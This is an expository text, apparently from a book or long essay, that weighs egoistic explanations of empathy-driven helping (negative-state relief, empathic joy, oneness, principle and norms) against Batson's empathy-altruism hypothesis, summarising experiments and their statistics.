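People who feel sorry for someone often feel sad as well. Cialdini suggested that this sadness explains why they help, because most adults have learned that helping makes them feel better. On this account, called negative-state relief, a concerned helper is mainly trying to cheer herself up.

### From empathy to sadness to helping

According to the negative-state relief model, taking the perspective of someone who is suffering makes people temporarily sad, and they help in order to feel better. In this model, helping improves their mood because others thanked and praised them for it when they were children, until it became rewarding in itself. In 1987, Cialdini and five colleagues wrote that helping "can be used instrumentally to restore mood".

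If people have to learn that helping feels good, sadness should affect children and adults differently, and it seems to. A bad mood does not make very young children more helpful. Kenrick, Baumann and Cialdini found in 1979 that it made schoolchildren more generous only when they could expect a direct social reward. Adults in a bad mood can become more generous without expecting one. The model does not cover every bad mood, since anger and frustration tend to produce reactions that conflict with helping.

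Batson and Shaw distinguish Cialdini's account from the idea that people help for praise or pride. On that view, helping someone you pity earns a special reward. For Cialdini, the reward is the same as usual, but empathy makes people need it more, as a hungry man wants a sandwich more than someone who has just eaten. His account is also consistent with the results of the escape experiments. Sadness can linger after a person leaves the room, so a sad person may not expect leaving to bring relief.

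To test the model, researchers have to change how helping can affect a person's mood. The table shows whether people who feel strong concern would be expected to help more than people who feel little.

| Situation | If they want to relieve their sadness | If they want the other person's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else is likely to cheer them up | Yes | Yes |
| Something has already cheered them up | No | Yes |
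| They expect something to cheer them up whether or not they help | No | Yes |
| They believe that nothing can change their mood for now | No | Yes |

The prediction in the last row is the most surprising. People who think they are stuck with their sadness should not help more, even if they are as sad as anyone else, because they do not expect helping to make them feel better.

### A drug that fixed people's moods

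In 1973, Cialdini, Darby and Vincent had participants either cause harm or witness it. Participants who then received money or approval helped no more than a comparison group that had seen no harm, while those who received nothing helped more. Guilt is an unlikely explanation, because witnesses helped as much as those who had caused the harm.

Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini (1984) tested the prediction about fixed moods. They put participants in a happy, neutral or sad mood and gave them a placebo. Half of each group believed that the drug would temporarily keep their mood from changing. Sad participants helped more than usual only if they thought their mood could change. Happy participants helped more either way, which suggests that they were not helping in order to stay happy.

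This is good evidence that sad people sometimes help to feel better. But the experiment varied people's moods, not their concern for the person they could help, so it could not show why concerned people help. The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz also noted that sadness increases helping in some experiments, especially when the effort is small and the cause is worthy, but reduces it in others. And many of the people who felt concern for Elaine offered to take electric shocks, which were unlikely to improve their mood.

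Cialdini and his colleagues applied the model to empathy in their 1987 experiments. They asked some participants to take a victim's perspective, and varied whether helping could still improve participants' mood. They did this by giving people a reward, such as payment or praise, before the chance to help, or by making them believe that their sadness could not change.

Participants who took the victim's perspective became sadder, but they helped less if they thought their sadness could not change. Their ratings of their own sadness predicted how much they helped, while their ratings of empathy did not. Cialdini's group concluded that people who feel concern for a victim help in order to relieve their own sadness.

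The comparison of ratings is the weaker part of this evidence. Sadness and concern tend to rise together, so whichever one a questionnaire measures more accurately can look like the only cause of helping. The reduced helping is harder to dismiss, because the researchers manipulated what participants believed about their moods.

### Distraction and the later tests

Batson and Shaw think the 1987 procedure also distracted people. An unexpected payment, or news about what a drug does, could take a participant's mind off the victim. The participant might then feel less concern and so help less, as Batson would also predict.

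They recommend a different design, in which some participants learn that a pleasant experience is coming whether or not they help. Mark Schaller and Cialdini used it in 1988 and claimed support for negative-state relief, but admitted that the evidence was weak. The amount of help people offered fitted their model better than Batson's, but the difference was statistically reliable only in an unplanned analysis that accounted for the time of semester and did not correct for the extra testing. The proportion of people who helped fitted Batson's hypothesis at least as well as theirs.

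Unplanned analyses are risky because each one is another chance to be fooled by luck. If a researcher tries five independent analyses of data that contain no real effect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.23.$$

The worry applies even if nobody tried five analyses, since a researcher who sees the data before choosing an analysis may pick one that happens to support the hypothesis.

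David Schroeder and four colleagues also published a test in 1988 and did not find support for Cialdini's explanation. In 1989, Batson and six colleagues reported two experiments much like Schaller and Cialdini's. In one, participants could take electric shocks in place of another student of their own sex. In the other, they could give time to help a young woman who was supporting her brother and sister after their parents' deaths.

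May describes how the researchers led participants to expect a change of mood. They told some that they would watch a short video of a kind known to cause strong feelings of happiness, and led others to expect one that would make them moderately sad. Each participant named a film or television programme that might belong in the category, and the experimenter assured them that the video would be just that sort of thing. Checks confirmed that participants believed this.

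Concerned participants still helped more than others when they expected the happy video. They could have refused to help, avoided the shocks and still cheered up from the video. Distraction is also a less plausible explanation, because both groups had to think about films.

Batson and Shaw do not accept the 1987 experiments as a fair test. Cialdini's group acknowledged ambiguities and inconsistencies in its evidence but still claimed that the evidence supported its view. Batson and Shaw judged negative-state relief "probably wrong", though they added that "we may be the ones who are wrong". The later design is better and its results favour Batson and Shaw, but Schaller and Cialdini's mixed findings leave open the possibility that some concerned people helped partly to improve their own mood.

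### Sadness about a particular person

Sober and Wilson accept that these experiments undermine Cialdini's original model, but think their own version survives, because it holds that only the victim's relief can cure the sadness. They ask why anyone would expect music to cure it. May replies that Batson's happy video was a much more promising cure than music.

He also compares empathy to hearing a joke. If people who had just heard a joke were more likely than others to choose a comedy on television, we would conclude that the joke had made them want a comedy, not that it had convinced them that only a comedy could entertain them. Similarly, May thinks empathy is more likely to make people want the victim to get help than to convince them that nothing else could improve their mood. The comparison is imperfect, because sadness is often about something in a way that a wish for entertainment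 is not.

Batson replied in 2000 that Sober and Wilson had restated aversive-arousal reduction, which the escape experiments had already ruled out. May disagrees because a person who leaves the room might expect to stay sad. In more relevant later work by Stocks and colleagues, concerned participants kept helping even when they expected to stop thinking about the victim, and it is hard to see how people could stay sad about someone they had forgotten. A vague low mood might last, but a happy video should relieve it.

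In 1991, Cialdini objected to Batson's "one-at-a-time pattern of assault on egoistic alternatives". People who are offered a happy video might still help to avoid guilt, and people who have an excuse that removes the guilt might still help to relieve sadness. An experiment that tests only one of these motives would then fail to show that their helping is selfish. This is a fair criticism, but it requires that whenever researchers satisfy one selfish motive, another is strong enough to keep helping at about the same level.

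In *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping*, Maner, Luce and colleagues measured several motives together to test whether empathic concern was still linked to helping after accounting for a range of non-altruistic motives. The researchers, who included Cialdini, stated their conclusion in the subtitle, "Still no evidence for altruism".

Such an analysis may remove part of the effect of concern along with that of sadness, because someone who cares about a friend will be sad when the friend suffers. Maner and Matthew Gailliot later found that, after controlling for egoistic motives, concern was still linked to willingness to help relatives but not strangers. If that is right, the statistical approach supports altruism toward relatives but leaves in doubt altruism toward strangers, such as those in Batson's experiments. By then Cialdini was also arguing that concerned people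 help because they feel at one with the person in need.

### Helping to share in joy

Adam Smith wrote that a man may need other people's happiness though he gains nothing from it "except the pleasure of seeing it". In 1989, Kyle Smith, Jack Keating and Ezra Stotland proposed that concerned people help because they want this pleasure. A concerned witness, they wrote, "helps in order to be happy". Their explanation is known as the empathic-joy hypothesis.

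None of the tests of pride and guilt could count against the theory that people help in order to share in the victim's joy. People can share in a victim's relief whether it comes from help or luck. An excuse for not helping would not tempt people who wanted that pleasure, because it would give them nothing to be happy about.

People who help for the joy of seeing someone recover need to find out that the victim is better. Smith, Keating and Stotland therefore told some participants that they would learn how their help had worked out, and told others they would not. If this joy is the motive, concern for the victim should increase helping only among participants who expect the news.

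The instructions to take the victim's perspective increased helping in both groups, contrary to the hypothesis. But a check suggested that the manipulation had failed, so the researchers set this result aside. Instead, they subtracted each participant's rating of distress from her rating of empathy and divided participants at the midpoint. Among participants who expected no news, those with higher scores helped no more than the rest, as the hypothesis predicts.

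Batson and Shaw question whether the difference in ratings was a valid measure in this procedure. One drawback is that someone who felt great concern and equally great distress would get the same score as someone who felt neither. Grouping people by their own reactions has the same weakness here as in the 1983 experiment. Batson and Shaw thought the experiment slightly favoured their side, but they put little weight on it and called for more tests.

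Batson and five colleagues reported three experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). One gave participants a chance to help a young woman and varied whether they would hear about her improvement. The results were consistent with the empathy-altruism hypothesis and did not show the pattern predicted by the empathic-joy hypothesis.

In the other two experiments, participants heard about a person in need but had no chance to help. They could choose between a second interview with that person and an interview with someone else. Before choosing, they learned that experts put the chance of a substantial improvement by the second interview at 20%, 50% or 80%.

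The reasoning is easiest to follow with a little arithmetic. Suppose good news would bring a listener pleasure $J$ and bad news would bring displeasure $D$. If the chance of improvement is $p$, the second interview is worth on average

$$pJ-(1-p)D.$$

If $J$ and $D$ are equal, this comes to $-0.6J$ at 20%, zero at 50% and $+0.6J$ at 80%. Someone who wanted only joy should avoid the interview when improvement is unlikely and choose it when improvement is likely. Even if bad news did not upset her, the interview would be worth four times as much at 80% as at 20%.

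Participants who had taken the person's perspective chose the second interview more often than those who had not, but they did not choose it more often when good news was more likely. The less concerned participants showed weak signs of doing so, and they may have been the ones seeking good news.

These people seem to have wanted to know how the person was, even when the news would probably be bad. We would expect this if they cared about her, though they may also have wanted to end their own suspense. Sober and Wilson do not think that the experiments rule out empathic joy. The experiment that let people help without hearing the result is a more direct test, because it measured helping rather than the choice of an interview. Its weakness is that helpers can enjoy imagining a happy outcome without ever hearing about it.

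### The pleasure of giving

Economists call the pleasure people get from the act of giving a "warm glow", a term James Andreoni made popular around 1990. Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton reported in 2008 that people told to spend a small sum on others ended the day happier than people told to spend it on themselves.

Some scholars infer that people who help out of emotion are selfish because they want psychological rewards. Barasch, Levine and colleagues (2014) describe this view and cite Cialdini's work as an example. But the happiness of people who spent money on others in research by Dunn and her colleagues cannot show why anyone chooses to give, because the researchers had decided who would spend money that way. It supports only weak hedonism, the view that reaching a goal brings pleasure.

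People can also enjoy another's gain without having chosen to give. In a 2007 study, William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart scanned people's brains while money was transferred from their accounts to a food bank. Areas associated with reward became more active even when the payment was compulsory, like a tax, and more active still when people gave voluntarily. The extra activity may reflect a warm glow from giving, but the response to compulsory payments suggests that people were also pleased that the food bank got the money.

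Some people seem to give because it feels good. In an experiment that Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman published in 2008, the experimenters fixed the total a charity would receive by reducing their own contribution by whatever the participant gave. A gift therefore could not benefit the charity, yet more than half of the participants gave something, and the average gift was about a fifth of their money. A wish to enjoy giving would explain this well, though some participants may have felt obliged to give or misunderstood the rules.

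A person who wants only the enjoyment of giving has no reason to mind if her gift makes no difference, as long as it still feels like giving. But concerned participants did better on Batson's qualifying test when they thought it was hard, and so seemed to care whether their help would work.

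## Helping others because they feel like part of oneself

The explanations that attribute helping to escape, guilt, pride or sadness all assume that the helper and the person in need are two people with separate interests. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues questioned this assumption. They suggested that people see part of themselves in those they are close to. If so, helping a close friend is partly helping oneself, and we should not call it selfless.

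The psychologist Melvin Lerner had made a similar point more bluntly in 1980. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that our kindness to victims we identify with is kindness "for our own sweet, innocent selves". Batson and Shaw accepted in 1991 that altruism makes sense only if helpers distinguish themselves from the people they help, but they doubted that anyone really loses this distinction, "except perhaps in some mystical states".

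### How another person could become part of the self

Cialdini and colleagues call the sense of a shared or merged identity "oneness" and suggest two ways it could arise. One is perspective-taking. Mark Davis and colleagues found in 1996 that people who had taken a stranger's perspective afterwards saw more of themselves in that person. The other is closeness. Arthur Aron and others found that people were slower to decide whether a trait described them if someone close to them did not share it, as if they had trouble separating their view of themselves from their view of the other person.

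The other way is evolutionary. Kinship, friendship, similarity and familiarity are signs that two people may share genes, and people may have evolved to feel at one with anyone who shows these signs. Cialdini and colleagues infer that the "self" in self-interest can lie partly in another person's body.

Researchers who explain helping by a sense of shared identity do not think that people mistake someone else's body for their own. If a woman stubs her toe, her husband's toe does not hurt, though he may wince because someone he shares an identity with is in pain.

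On this account, empathic concern mainly signals to a person that she is probably at one with someone else, and this oneness makes her help. Batson had proposed in 1995 that people learn from their concern how much they value another's welfare. Cialdini's group could accept that, but added that people value the other's welfare because they see themselves in him. They call the resulting motive "nonaltruistic" rather than "egoistic" because they think that neither selfishness nor selflessness means much once the boundary between two people has blurred.

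### Three studies of imagined help

In the first study, 90 students at Arizona State University each thought of a real person of their own sex: a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close family member. They described this person in writing and then imagined that he or she had just been evicted. They chose one of seven options for how much they would help. The researchers scored each option by how burdensome other students had judged it to be. Doing nothing scored 0, handing over an apartment guide 0.6, offering a week's stay 4.2, and offering a rent-free home 8.3.

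The students also rated their concern, distress and sadness. The researchers measured oneness by combining two answers. Students chose which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best represented the relationship, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person. The table gives the averages.

| | Near stranger | Acquaintance | Good friend | Close family member |
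|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help offered | 1.20 | 4.13 | 6.63 | 6.89 |
| Empathic concern | 3.04 | 4.36 | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| Oneness | 1.52 | 3.16 | 4.52 | 4.57 |

Students felt about as much concern for an acquaintance as for a sibling, but offered the sibling far more help. Something besides concern must explain that difference, and oneness matched the amount of help much more closely. The results fit the genetic explanation less well, since good friends scored almost the same as family on both oneness and help.

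The researchers then used regression to estimate how much more help went with each extra point of concern among people who were alike on the other ratings in the analysis. When they included only concern and the student's sex, each extra point of concern went with 0.90 more points of help. This figure fell to 0.62 after they added distress and sadness, and to 0.11, which they could not distinguish from zero, after they added oneness. In that last analysis, each extra point of oneness went with 1.10 more points of help. Adding oneness after all the other ratings raised the explained share of the variation in helping by 30 percentage points, while adding concern last raised it by 0.36 percentage points.

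The second study repeated this with 74 students and a sadder story, in which the person they had described died in an accident and left two children without a home. Students could choose options ranging from giving $10 to raising the children as their own. In the third study, 263 students imagined one of these two situations or a trivial one, in which the person needed to make a phone call. The most generous option in the phone call situation was to miss class on an exam day to drive the person to a phone.

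| Situation | Concern alone | After adding other motives | After adding oneness | Unique share of variance: oneness | Unique share of variance: concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, eviction | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 30% | 0.36% |
| Study 2, orphaned children | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| Study 3, phone call | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Study 3, eviction | 1.09 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 14% | 0.7% |
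| Study 3, orphaned children | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 13.5% | 0.9% |

The first three columns of figures show how much help increased with each extra point of concern. The pattern also held among the students in the third study who had thought of a near stranger. This matters because the people Batson's participants could help were nearly always strangers.

### What the analysis can show about causes

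People with yellow fingers get more lung cancer than other people. If we compare only people who smoke equally, the link mostly disappears, because smoking causes both the stains and the cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, partly through tar, but the link between them also shrinks if we compare only people with equal amounts of tar in their lungs. A regression gives much the same result in both cases, so we can't tell from the regression which case we have.

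Cialdini and colleagues treat concern as a side effect of oneness that does not itself cause helping, but it could equally be a cause. If feeling sorry for someone makes people feel at one with her, and this makes them help, then concern causes helping, and controlling for oneness hides the effect. The researchers themselves think that concern and oneness each produce the other. A woman who already cares deeply about her brother would also plausibly choose the overlapping circles because she cares.

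A third possibility is that the circles and "we" both mostly measure how close a relationship is. Closeness brings duties as well as affection, so a student may offer his brother a bed because he thinks brothers owe each other that. The researchers chose at random whom each student would think about, so the studies are good evidence that closeness increases the help people say they would give. But the researchers did not vary oneness separately from closeness. They reply that even within each kind of relationship, concern did not predict helping once they accounted for oneness. However, eight of the 12 groups they tested this way had 22 students or fewer, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

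The researchers have a better answer to the suspicion that oneness predicted helping more strongly than concern did only because they measured it more accurately. Their concern ratings were, if anything, slightly more consistent with one another than their oneness ratings. Severe need increased concern but not oneness, so the two measures capture different things.

It is less clear that concern had no effect of its own. In all five tests its coefficient stayed above zero after the researchers added oneness. In the second study, the 95% confidence interval implied by the published result runs from about −0.26 to 1.00, which includes the 0.84 they started with. Since the five tests used different students, we can combine them by converting each result to a standard score, adding the scores and dividing by the square root of five. The first study gives no exact test result, so it counts here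 as zero:

$$\frac{0+1.16+1.20+1.44+1.05}{\sqrt{5}}\approx 2.17.$$

If concern had no effect beyond oneness, a combined score this far from zero would occur only about 3% of the time. This suggests that a small link between concern and helping remains.

Nobody in these studies actually helped anyone. On average, students said they would give an acquaintance, someone they might chat with for a few minutes on campus, help that scored about the same as letting the person stay with them for a week. One may doubt that many would have done so. Cialdini's group defended the method by pointing out that it reproduced the link between concern and helping that others had found when participants thought the need was real. But those earlier experiments had not measured oneness, so they don't show whether oneness is linked with real help.

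Some evidence suggests that a shared identity affects real behaviour. In *Identity and Emergency Intervention*, Levine, Prosser and colleagues found that soccer fans helped an injured stranger more often when the stranger wore their own team's shirt than when the stranger wore a rival team's shirt or a plain one. But supporting the same team as someone is very different from feeling that they are part of oneself, and the fans may have helped for any of the motives discussed so far.

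### Batson's experiments and the replies

Batson and five colleagues (1997) tested the idea on strangers in two experiments, reported in *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging?* Participants heard about a young woman in need. Half tried to remain objective and half imagined her feelings. Half of each group learned that she attended their own university, and the other half that she attended a rival one.

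The researchers measured merging in three ways. They used the overlapping circles, asked participants how similar they thought the woman was to them, and had participants rate both themselves and her on a list of attributes. The researchers treated small differences between the two sets of ratings as a sign of merging.

In both experiments, participants who felt more empathy were more willing to help, whichever university the woman attended, and none of the three measures could account for this. The design has an advantage over Cialdini's because the researchers assigned the instructions at random and the woman was a stranger to everyone, so family duty cannot explain the result. As in similar studies, the instructions to remain objective may have reduced helping for reasons unrelated to concern.

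In two later experiments, reported in *Empathy-motivated helping* (2006), empathy had a stronger effect on people's intentions to help when the person in need belonged to their own group. The first experiment used cultural groups and the second used groups created in the laboratory. This result fits the idea of oneness, but it could also be that people are more ready to act on altruistic concern for someone from their own group.

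Steven Neuberg, Cialdini and four colleagues replied to Batson at once, in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?*. They argued that a proper test must consider the plausible nonaltruistic motives, measure them well, and check whether empathy still predicts helping after controlling for all of them together. They thought Batson's experiments met none of these requirements. They presented new data and reanalyses of old data to support the oneness explanation, and concluded that empathy by itself leads at best to "superficial helping".

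If Neuberg and his colleagues are right, altruism may be too weak to explain help that requires a large sacrifice. That would matter a great deal in practice, but it would not show that psychological egoism is true, because even an altruistic desire strong enough only for small favours would refute it.

In 2002, Maner and colleagues addressed one criticism of the 1997 studies by using the perspective-taking instructions from the experiments that had supported Batson, instead of varying how close the relationship was. Their conclusion, "still no evidence for altruism", remains open to doubt because they controlled for feelings that concern may itself produce.

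### Ruling out selfish motives one at a time

Neuberg's third requirement comes from Cialdini's 1991 objection that Batson had ruled out selfish motives one at a time. Cialdini and colleagues add that a motive may be weak in one setting and strong in another, so an experiment that finds no sign of sadness as a motive among people offered one kind of task does not rule it out in other settings.

The objection has some force because the experiments were small. Suppose that empathy raises the rate of helping by 50 percentage points, and that the increase comes entirely from five selfish motives that contribute ten points each. Removing one motive should reduce the increase from 50 points to 40. In a group of 11, like those who watched Elaine, that is a difference of about one person. Five such experiments could each appear to rule out a motive that was partly responsible for the increase.

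But if this had happened, we would expect small drops in helping across many experiments. In two of the best-known ones, helping rose instead. Slightly more of the women who resembled Elaine helped when they could leave, and those told to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time when nobody would know if they refused. Two results prove little, and the effect of the instructions in Janet's case has been hard to reproduce, but both results go against what the example predicts.

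An egoist could instead argue that whenever one motive disappears, another takes its place. But each substitute motive would also have to be stronger in concerned people than in others. Some experiments also removed more than one motive. For example, a woman who secretly turned Janet down escaped blame and would never have to meet her.

Batson wrote in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation, "or any combination of them", could account for the evidence. His claim about combinations is too confident. To test them properly, researchers could let people refuse in private and with a good excuse, after telling them that they will watch a happy video and won't hear what happened to the victim. If concerned people still helped more than others, the objection that a combination of egoistic motives explains their helping would be much weaker. Cialdini's group prefers to measure all the motives and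 control for them, which is easier but leaves the causes uncertain. May, who generally sides with Batson, is unsure whether a more developed version of the objection succeeds.

### Whether oneness makes a motive selfish

Even if oneness is the real cause of helping, it does not follow that the helper wants something for herself. Francis Hutcheson answered a version of the argument that it does in 1725. He imagined an opponent who said that parents love their children only because the children are like them, and so the parents love their own likeness.

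The argument relies on two meanings of "the same". Two copies of a book are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are still two books. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophia saves money at 30 for herself at 70. She may be very different by then, but she will be the same person, so her saving is self-interested. A man who gives money to his identical twin has given it to someone else, however alike they are.

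Oneness undermines the case for altruism only if helpers believe they are numerically identical with the people they help, meaning literally the same person. None of the measures shows that they believe this. Ratings of similarity and of shared attributes concern qualitative identity, or how alike two people are, and it is hard to say exactly what the overlapping circles measure. Use of the word "we" even suggests that helpers see themselves and the other as separate people, since nobody uses it for just one person.

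May (2011), in *Egoism, Empathy, and Self-Other Merging*, asks what a helper who feels merged with another person could be thinking. If she believed that she existed in two bodies, her help would be straightforwardly selfish. But this belief would be a delusion, and there is no reason to think that listening to a sad story induces it. Cialdini's group explicitly denies that people are confused in this way.

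The helper's idea of who is who might instead be blurred, so that she ultimately desires the good of someone who is not definitely herself or the other person. May doubts that people can have such thoughts, and he argues that the thoughts could not explain her helping. To reach for a cup of coffee, a person must represent it as over there and not part of herself, and to help Elaine she must likewise represent Elaine as someone else. This argument is not decisive, because a helper could know where Elaine is and still want something vaguer, such as that things go well for "us". But May also argues that if her ultimate desire is even partly for another person's benefit, it is at least partly altruistic, so egoism would be false even in that case.

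Finally, the helper might see some of her own characteristics in the other person, such as her age, politics or sense of humour. This likeness explains why she cares about him, but she still wants to improve another person's welfare rather than her own.

Miyazono and Inarimori (2021), in *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification*, defend merging against May by treating it as joining a group. On their view, a man who feels empathy for Elaine comes to think of the two of them as "we" and to see her welfare as part of "our" welfare, which he can do without any strange beliefs. They cite a 1971 experiment in which Henri Tajfel and colleagues told people, at random, that they preferred the paintings of Klee or of Kandinsky. People then favoured members of their own group when sharing out money. Participants in Elaine's experiment likewise learned that she resembled them before they had a chance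 to help her.

This view does not easily explain why people also feel for complete strangers, such as a woman trapped in a burning building or hungry children on another continent. Miyazono and Inarimori suggest that people may identify with these strangers after all, or that something other than empathy may make them help. If the first answer is right, the group people identify with would include nearly anyone who can suffer. It would have to include animals too, since the students in Batson's 2005 experiment felt more concern for an injured dog than for an injured student, even though they rated the student as more like themselves.

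Miyazono and Inarimori conclude that such helping is altruistic for the individual and egoistic for the group. But psychological egoism is a claim about individuals. A man who ultimately wants "us" to be well cannot get what he wants unless Elaine is well, so by May's test his desire is not egoistic. May (2017) notes in *Empathy and Intersubjectivity* that some theorists even see the blurring of self and other as the source of a radical form of altruism, while Cialdini's group drew the opposite conclusion from it.

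## Helping from principle, social norm or habit

Batson argues for altruism by elimination. Having tested one self-interested motive after another, he invokes Sherlock Holmes's rule that the last explanation left must be true, however unlikely it seems, once all the others have proved impossible. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. People who feel more concern for someone in need give more help.
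2. What they ultimately want is either some good for themselves or the good of the person in need.
3. No known self-interested goal explains the evidence.
4. So at least some of them ultimately want the good of the person in need.

Cialdini and other critics have mostly attacked the third step, but the second is also doubtful. People may help because they think it right, because those around them expect it of everyone, or out of habit. Batson and Shaw acknowledged in 1991 that someone whose ultimate goal is to uphold justice is neither egoistic nor altruistic, and that neither word applies to a person who acts automatically, without any goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls Batson's conclusion premature, even if he has refuted every plausible egoistic account.

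This gap does little to support psychological egoism, since an ultimate desire to do one's duty would refute it as surely as an altruistic desire would. The rival accounts also have to explain why the women who resembled Elaine helped her more, since a principle of helping those who are suffering applies to her whether or not she shares their interests. Concern may draw people's attention to her suffering and so remind them of the principle. That is plausible, but it is an added assumption, like the egoist's assumption that concerned people expect more guilt.

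### Acting on principle

Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002), in *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, add two motives to egoism and altruism. One is collectivism, in which the ultimate goal is the welfare of a group, such as a family, a nation or the homeless. The other is principlism, in which the ultimate goal is to uphold a moral principle. They think moral principles have the advantage of applying to everyone, while concern tends to favour particular people. But people are good at finding reasons why a principle does not apply to them, for example why it is fair to store their nuclear waste in someone else's backyard.

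A sincere wish to do right could explain much of what Batson's concerned participants did, since neither leaving easily nor watching a happy video would satisfy that wish. Oster's students with strong personal norms behaved in much the same way.

The colour-naming experiment gives only slight evidence against this explanation, because just two of its punishment words, "duty" and "oblige", were about obligation. Those words should have slowed down anyone who was thinking about her obligations, but concerned participants who were slower on the punishment words as a group did not help more. In 2011 Batson said that he knew of no clear evidence that upholding a principle is ever an ultimate goal, and none that ruled it out.

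### Tossing a coin to look fair

Batson tested moral motivation more directly by letting people assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another student. One task earned raffle tickets for a $30 prize, and the other was dull and earned nothing. Participants chose alone, behind a closed door, and believed the other student would never know that anyone had chosen. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reported three small studies of this kind with 80 women in all. In the first, which did not mention morality, 16 of 20 gave themselves the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

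In the second study, the researchers suggested tossing a coin as a fair method and supplied one. Ten of the 20 women tossed it, and nine of those ten took the better task. A fair coin would favour the person tossing it at least nine times out of ten with a probability of only

$$\frac{10+1}{2^{10}}\approx 0.011.$$

Some of the women must have ignored the result or tossed again until they liked it. The women who didn't toss the coin took the better task about as often, so the coin made hardly any difference to who got it, but it did affect how people judged themselves. According to Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, those who took the better task after a toss rated the morality of their choice 7.11 on a nine-point scale, while those who had not used the coin rated theirs 3.56.

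Batson uses "moral hypocrisy" for the wish to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifice of being moral, and "moral integrity" for the wish to actually be moral. In *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen checked whether the high ratings came from people who had won the toss honestly, and found no support for this. People who lost the toss but took the better task anyway still rated themselves at 5.56, against 3.89 for those who took it without tossing. Labelling the sides of the coin to make the result clear did not stop the cheating.

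Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiment with 161 students at Michigan State University, using Batson's materials. About 70% of the 81 who tossed the coin took the better task. This is far more than chance would produce, but it suggests less cheating than Batson found. If everyone who wins the toss takes the better task, and a share $c$ of the losers take it too, the proportion of tossers who end up with it is

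$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}c,\quad\text{so}\quad c=2s-1.$$

Batson's 90% implies that about 80% of the losers cheated, and Defever's 70% implies about 40%. Defever's sample was larger, and on its figures most people who lost the toss accepted the result, even though, as far as they knew, nobody would have found out if they had cheated. Some of them may have suspected, correctly, that the researchers were watching.

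In one of Batson's earlier studies, a mirror on the wall eliminated the cheating, apparently because it made people compare their actions with their own standards. Defever could not reproduce this effect. Students in Defever's study took the better task after 68% of tosses when the mirrors were turned away, 73% when one mirror faced them and 70% when many did.

People may also start out meaning to be fair but give up when they see what they would lose. *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* calls this "overpowered integrity" and reports evidence for it as well as for hypocrisy. In *What's Wrong with Morality?* (2011), Batson concluded that, overall, there is considerable evidence for hypocrisy and very little for integrity. If he is right, people probably did not take electric shocks for Elaine out of principle.

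Sie doubts that the participants were breaking a principle they held. She imagines two people who kneel at the same moment to pick up a stranger's groceries and both see an expensive bracelet. Each has an equal claim, and tossing a coin seems natural. If one of them had arrived earlier and seen it alone, offering the latecomer a toss would be kind, but few people would think it was required. The student who divides the tasks is arguably more like the early arrival, and may have accepted the equal-chance rule only because the experimenter mentioned it. Nearly all the women in Batson's first study did say, without any such hint, that taking the better task was not the moral choice. But people often admit that they could have behaved better without thinking they did wrong.

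Another reason not to apply the coin studies to Elaine is that the other student in those studies faced only a boring task. Someone who is casual about dividing tasks fairly may still take a duty to relieve suffering quite seriously.

In their 2024 replication of the experiment with Janet, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough found that students who strongly endorsed a principle of caring for people in need offered more time than other students did, but mainly when the offer was private. If they had only wanted to appear caring, the difference should have been mainly in public, so this is some evidence of moral integrity. It doesn't show that they ultimately cared about the principle, since they may have endorsed it because they felt for others.

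### Following social norms

Moral principles such as justice are only some of the rules people live by. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, define a norm as a rule about which actions are required, permissible or forbidden, whether or not a law or institution backs it. They argue that people are motivated to comply with norms as ultimate ends, though people may also comply to avoid trouble. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* adds that once a person internalizes a norm, rewards and punishments have less effect on whether she follows it.

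Every known society has norms, and children learn their own group's norms early and reliably. These norms vary a good deal between societies. The Semai of Malaysia forbid hitting and even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America permit violence to settle disputes and admire displays of fighting spirit. Most societies have rules that favour sharing and helping, at least in some circumstances.

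An ultimate desire to comply with a helping norm would be neither egoistic nor altruistic. It could also explain why people help in secret and when they could easily leave. According to the Stanford entry, defenders of altruism have not even begun to rule out such explanations, and there are so many possible norms that the task looks endless. It is more manageable if we require a norm to explain why concern increases helping. A general norm of helping would explain this only if concern made people notice that the norm applied. A norm of helping those one feels sorry for would explain it, but then the link between concern and helping should differ in strength between societies with and without that norm.

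Researchers also disagree about whether people follow norms for their own sake. Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, describe several competing explanations of why people follow norms and fit them into a theory of how people learn from rewards. Someone who has internalized a norm may follow it only to avoid the shame of breaking it, in which case the motive is egoistic.

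### Help without a goal

Some helping may have no ultimate goal. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) distinguishes three brain systems that can produce an action. The goal-directed system predicts the outcome of each option and selects the one that best serves the person's current goals. The habitual system repeats actions that were rewarded in similar situations before, without predicting what they will lead to now. The Pavlovian system produces inborn reactions to things that mattered in our evolutionary past, such as food or danger.

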